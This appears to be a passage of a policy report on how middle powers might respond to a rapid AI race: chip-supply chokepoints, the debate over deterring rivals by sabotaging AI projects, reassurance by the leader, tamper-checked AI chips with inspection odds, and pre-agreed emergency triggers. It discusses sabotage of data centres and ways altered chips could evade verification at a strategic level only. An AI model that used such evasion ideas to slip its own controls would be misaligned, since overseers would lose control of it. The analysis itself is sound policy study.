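| Months | Access to foreign AI | Both governments and the company | The supplier can end it |
| Months | Pooled use of existing computers | The computers' owners | Too few chips to train the best models |
| Years | Public data centres and frontier laboratories | Legislature, investors, local authorities | Chips, electricity and researchers are scarce |
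| Years | Chip plants | Legislature and investors | Builders need foreign machines |

A military alert needs the fewest people. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, a handful of American officials put US forces on higher alert in a single night. A chip plant needs far more people and takes years to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC announced a plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

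Most of the quickest measures restrict or threaten another country. Measures that build up a country's own strength take longer because they need money, equipment and votes. An unprepared government may therefore turn to coercion when it knows least about the danger.

European governments already share supercomputers, and could use them within weeks to run one of the Chinese models that anyone can download. This would keep some public services going during another American cut-off, but those services would then depend on a Chinese model. Governments can also repair their networks and keep manual backups. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which proposes a strategy for the United States, puts this kind of resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. Resilience is useful even if no decisive lead ever appears.

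Governments would do best to make AI access agreements early. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, warns that countries that assume AI will be available when they need it may end up scrambling for it "at the eleventh hour", on coercive terms. Forethought, a research group, suggests that democracies such as Britain and Japan should help the United States compete with China in return for guaranteed access, but admits that the guarantee is the hard part. Such a deal should also cover when access begins, since a few American companies had a two-month head start with the most capable model in the spring of 2026, according to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers could keep more freedom of choice by acting together, since none can match the leaders alone.

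### Withholding supplies

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Chatham House notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC's plants in Taiwan make most of the chips, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory they use, and Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals. A government that controls one of these chokepoints could threaten to withhold supplies unless the leading country shared its AI.

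The leader's existing chips would keep working, however. If its computing power would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, the leader would have 80% of what it had planned three months after all deliveries stopped, 63% after six and 40% after a year. It could also move chips from serving customers to research, so the shortage might take months to slow its research.

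Withholding new EUV machines would take longer to affect chip production, because chipmakers would keep using the ones they have. Withdrawing the ASML engineers who maintain those machines would probably disrupt it sooner.

Supply restrictions can work quickly if the target has small stockpiles. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them. Some foreign car factories halted production within two months, and in June American negotiators agreed to ease some of their own export restrictions in return for faster licences. But China could withstand American retaliation far better than a middle power could.

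The best evidence on smaller countries comes from *Challenges to Chokepoints*. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former American and Dutch officials for it about the export controls on ASML's older machines. The United States restricted its own sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and pressed the Dutch to follow. The Dutch agreed in January 2023, introduced controls that June, and let ASML keep shipping some machines to China until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% to 29% in 2023.

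Dylan found that the Dutch and American governments had agreed on the timetable for the controls in advance, although the Dutch had seemed to be using their leverage to delay them. The Dutch also revoked some of the licences after Washington complained. The United States could have claimed legal authority over ASML's exports at any time because the machines contain American technology. One official called this option a "pistol on the table". President Joe Biden's administration held back mainly because it valued its alliances, and none of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

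Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a middle power real leverage only if the leader cannot easily replace the input, would lose more than the middle power from a cut-off, and could not make the middle power give in by retaliating. The Netherlands met only the first condition. The Dutch company ASML gets the light source for its EUV machines from San Diego, so a dispute with the US government could stop its production.

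This was a dispute over sales to China, and a country that feared for its independence might accept much greater losses. Several suppliers could also act together. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support, and each government added to the coalition would be another that could block action.

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sets out four scenarios based on how fast AI advances and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. The case for chokepoints is strongest in "Chokepoint World", where progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has both the motive and the ability to restrict access. The other three scenarios, "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", cover slower progress, a smaller gap, or both.

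Winter-Levy and colleagues think supply-chain leverage would help in almost every scenario, especially those where AI poses the greatest threat to middle powers. It would matter less if cheap models stayed close to the best ones, because losing access to the best would do little harm. If progress were slow, a government would at least have time to bargain. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise governments to keep their options open but not to wait for certainty, noting that Taiwan began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

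In a fast race, the leader could finish before a shortage of supplies hurt it. Control over supply chokepoints is therefore more useful for getting the leader to promise access to its AI beforehand than for restoring access after a cut-off.

### Threatening sabotage

Sabotage could give other states more time to respond by slowing the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state could begin by secretly disrupting the training of a model, then launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. If every government expected this, none would try to pull ahead.

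To keep such a confrontation under control, the proposal calls for rivals to tell each other what they would not tolerate and how they might respond, make their data centres more transparent, and build them far from cities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the arrangement could be stable only if each side could see and disable the other's projects.

Governments would have difficulty detecting a rival's AI advances. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a cheap and capable model (AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, 2025). Better algorithms can matter as much as the number of chips, and satellites cannot detect them. A government might also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a bid for dominance.

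There is also no clear moment to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI can improve in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, argues that what matters is the AI gap between two countries, so neither can simply watch for one particular model.

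Supporters of MAIM answer that fully automated AI research would be a recognisable threshold. One supporter, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, describes thousands of AI systems doing the research by themselves, probably for months, which would give rivals time to notice and intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja, in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, also consider fully automated research the most plausible path to dominance.

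This is a better threshold than the size of a data centre, but it would still be hard to verify. METR could measure Anthropic's speed-up only roughly, even with the company's cooperation. A foreign intelligence service would be deciding whether to attack based on much weaker evidence.

An attack might also fail. *Refining MAIM*, a paper from the American research institute MIRI, notes that such proposals rely on the assumption that successful attacks would prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI. But a developer can restore copies of a model and move its training elsewhere. Sabotage can also take a long time to prepare. Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant that American and Israeli agencies reportedly developed, took years of work and destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced within months.

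The danger of escalation is an even stronger reason for caution. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear strategy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if the leader protected its networks well, missiles might be its rivals' only remaining credible threat. Each side might also attack first because it expected the other to. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* predicts that both would watch each other's research "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

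The critics have the better case, because a policy of attacking at a certain point requires knowledge that governments are unlikely to have. Fear of sabotage may still make the leading country more cautious, even if nobody states a threat. Stealing that country's model would be less dangerous than attacking and would also narrow the gap.

### Reassurance by the leader

The leading country could instead try to convince its rivals that they do not need to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. This would also protect the United States, because a government that expects to remain independent has less reason to start a preventive war.

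The commitment problem arises again here. Patell and Guest point out that the officials who made a promise may leave office, and that those who stay may want different things once they have much more power. Spending money to show goodwill does not solve this, because an aggressive government would gladly spend it too if that kept its rivals from attacking until it was too strong to stop. Breaking its word would ruin its reputation, but a country that dominated all others might not care.

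Patell and Guest therefore propose changes to American institutions that would make a sudden attack harder to arrange. The defense secretary can keep details of the most secret weapons programmes from all but a few members of Congress, and Congress could forbid this for weapons developed with AI. Presidents can also delay telling Congress about covert operations, and Congress could restrict these delays.

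Congress could also demand a say before any first strike. An older bill on war powers covered only operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so an AI-run attack might have met neither condition. Congress did not pass that bill, or either of the two later ones that Patell and Guest cite. New oversight rules could alarm rivals by suggesting that weapons for such attacks were on the way.

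A bolder idea is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. To prevent this, the United States would have to attack the host at the same time as its main target.

The losses might still be too small to matter. If domination seemed worth $10 trillion, the threat of losing $300 billion in chips would not deter an aggressive leader. Patell and Guest recognise this problem and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

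Hendrycks and Khoja reject reassurance altogether because they think states cannot trust a rival that alone has superintelligence. They are right that words would not be enough, but reassurance does not have to remove all doubt. A government unsure whether an AI lead would be decisive may decide against war if it becomes a little more confident in the leader's restraint. That restraint needs to last only until others catch up or find another defence.

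American leaders have made little effort to reassure anyone. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president could promise restraint in a speech, but stronger guarantees would need laws that Congress has repeatedly failed to pass.

### Agreements that states can check

Governments could also agree to limit AI before anyone gained a large lead. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963, only the number of yearly on-site inspections separated the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, but that August they banned tests everywhere except underground, because each side could detect most of the banned tests from outside the other's territory. AI agreements could also begin with things that are easy to observe, such as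 very large data centres, though this would leave out better algorithms.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a more ambitious system in *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each advanced AI chip would contain an extra processor that could confirm how someone had used the chip, or block uses that broke an agreed rule. Two rivals that did not trust each other could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock itself if the two processors gave different results.

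Inspectors would watch the factories and examine a random sample of the finished chips. If they tested one in every thousand, the chance of catching at least one of n altered chips would be:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.999^n

The chance of catching a batch of altered chips would be less than 10% for a batch of 100, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. These odds would make it hard to build a large secret data centre with altered chips, but Aarne and Petrie point out that a single altered chip might be enough to take a powerful model out of the system.

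The system would also have to cover existing chips. If total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had the extra processor, the old chips would still provide 40% of computing power after one year and 16% after two. Meanwhile, governments would need a register of the old chips and inspectors to check where they were.

Time is the biggest obstacle. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take "several years" to develop, before factories could fit it to new chips. On that estimate, a full system would come too late for a race that took 26 months. Governments could start sooner with registers and inspectors, but those would leave more room for secret projects.

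### Making decisions in advance

A government could respond sooner to any of these dangers if it settled some of the arguments beforehand. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that US officials decide in advance how to punish the theft of AI models or an attack on data centres, write a detailed secret plan, and publish a shorter, deliberately vaguer warning.

The same approach works for responses that need money. A government can first agree on what counts as a warning, so ministers spend less time arguing about whether the danger is real. The legislature can then pass a law giving ministers limited powers if the warning appears, and set aside money for them to spend.

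When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union already had a law for giving large numbers of refugees temporary protection. Its governments had agreed on the law in 2001 but had never used it. They activated it eight days after the invasion. Members of the International Energy Agency, a group of mostly rich countries that keep emergency oil stocks, took five days to agree to release 60 million barrels.

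Officials also need to rehearse their response. A rehearsal can show that nobody has the authority to sign a contract, or that two ministries expect to use the same computers. The government then has to fix the problems it finds. Britain rehearsed a flu pandemic in 2016 but had fully acted on fewer than half of the lessons when COVID-19 arrived.

### An example of a trigger

Suppose a middle power passes a law requiring an independent technical institute to check every three months whether the leading country's AI progress has sharply accelerated. The law creates a €2 billion reserve for computing time, network repairs and access agreements. It gives ministers no power to attack anyone, postpone an election or censor the press.

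| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The institute reports a warning |
| 3 | The prime minister must activate the plan or publish reasons for refusing |
| 3–14 | Ministers may spend up to €200 million |
| 14 | The powers and the remaining money lapse unless the legislature approves them |
| 104 | The powers expire unless the legislature renews them for another 90 days |
| 284 | The powers end after at most two renewals, and any extension needs a new law |

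If the institute takes three months to detect the acceleration, the prepared government recognises the danger and decides how to respond within about three and a half months. The unprepared government in the earlier example needed 15 months. If the window is 12 months, the prepared government has about eight and a half months left to carry out its response.

An institute that checks for accelerating AI progress will have to accept false alarms. Suppose AI progress really is accelerating in 25 of every 1,000 checks, and the institute detects 20 of those cases. If it also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 975 checks, or about 49, only 20 of its 69 warnings (29%) will be real.

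This may still be worth the money. With four checks a year, the government would have a false alarm about once every five years. If the legislature recognises the mistake on day 14, each false alarm costs at most €200 million, or about €40 million a year on average. Otherwise, the government could waste up to €2 billion. A government that responded to the same warnings by attacking a data centre would choose the wrong target about seven times in ten. Automatic triggers therefore suit responses that a government can cancel, but are far too dangerous for sabotage.

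The institute could reduce false alarms by requiring a second, independent warning sign before it raises the alarm. If this sign were as accurate as the first, about 87% of warnings would be real, but the institute would miss 9 of the 25 accelerations instead of 5. In practice, the two signs might share an error. For example, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast relied heavily on METR's report, so a mistake in the report could also affect the forecast. Either way, after a few false alarms, ministers might start looking for reasons not to act. The leading country could also keep its best models secret to avoid setting off the alarm.

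### Powers that outlast the emergency

Expiry dates help less than their supporters hope. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave the American government wider surveillance powers. Many of these powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress briefly extended them and then made most of them permanent. The EU has repeatedly extended its temporary protection for Ukrainians, with good reason, because the war has continued. Legislators may renew a power because it is still needed or because they fear being blamed if something goes wrong after the power ends.

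It also matters which side has to win a vote. In 1976 Congress passed a law that let it end a president's emergency powers without the president's consent. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, the president has been able to veto that decision, so in practice Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In 2019 it voted to end an emergency that Trump had declared to build a border wall, but could not override his veto. In the example, by contrast, ministers lose their powers unless they win a new vote.

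The example also separates the institute that raises the alarm from the ministers who gain power from it. A determined government could still appoint loyal experts or call its critics a security risk. Much of the evidence about a rival's AI might come from spies, and keeping it secret would make such abuse easier. A committee with opposition members should therefore be able to see the secret evidence before the vote on day 14.

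An emergency law would be riskier in countries with weak courts and legislatures, as the emergency laws of 2020 showed. Those countries would probably be safer with a reserve fund and few new powers than with a broad emergency law. Even in a strong democracy, the legislature gives up some control during the two weeks before the vote, but this is easier to accept because it has debated the law in advance and can regain control quickly.

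### AI as an aid to government decisions

Governments could use AI to draft laws, estimate costs, compare bids and search contracts for mistakes. This might have helped Truman's officials, who took more than five months in 1950 to work out the cost of the build-up they had recommended. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might also help monitor arms control agreements and be less prone than people to emotion and some errors of judgement.

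AI can speed up only part of a government's decision-making. Suppose a decision takes nine months: officials spend four on analysis and drafting, and politicians spend five on bargaining and voting. If AI made the officials' work ten times faster, the decision would still take 5.4 months. AI could also help politicians understand a bill sooner, but it cannot consent on behalf of the people who will pay for the measure.

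In a crisis, ministers might follow an AI system's advice because they had no time to check it. Rendall and colleagues warn that decision-makers could rely too heavily on systems that adversaries can manipulate. If both sides used AI to decide faster, each might also feel it had less time to wait for better information.

These dangers would be greater if the leader supplied the AI. Its government could cut off access during a dispute, as the United States did in June 2026, and officials might no longer be able to do the work quickly by themselves. The supplier might also learn officials' concerns from their questions. Its model would be especially unsuitable for judging how far ahead the leader was, since a biased answer could delay the response by months.

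Governments could limit their dependence on a foreign model by running a weaker one on computers they control and comparing its answers with the foreign model's. They could also hold some of their rehearsals with the foreign model switched off. Even a backup a year behind the frontier could draft a contract or check a budget, which may be most of what a ministry needs in the first weeks.
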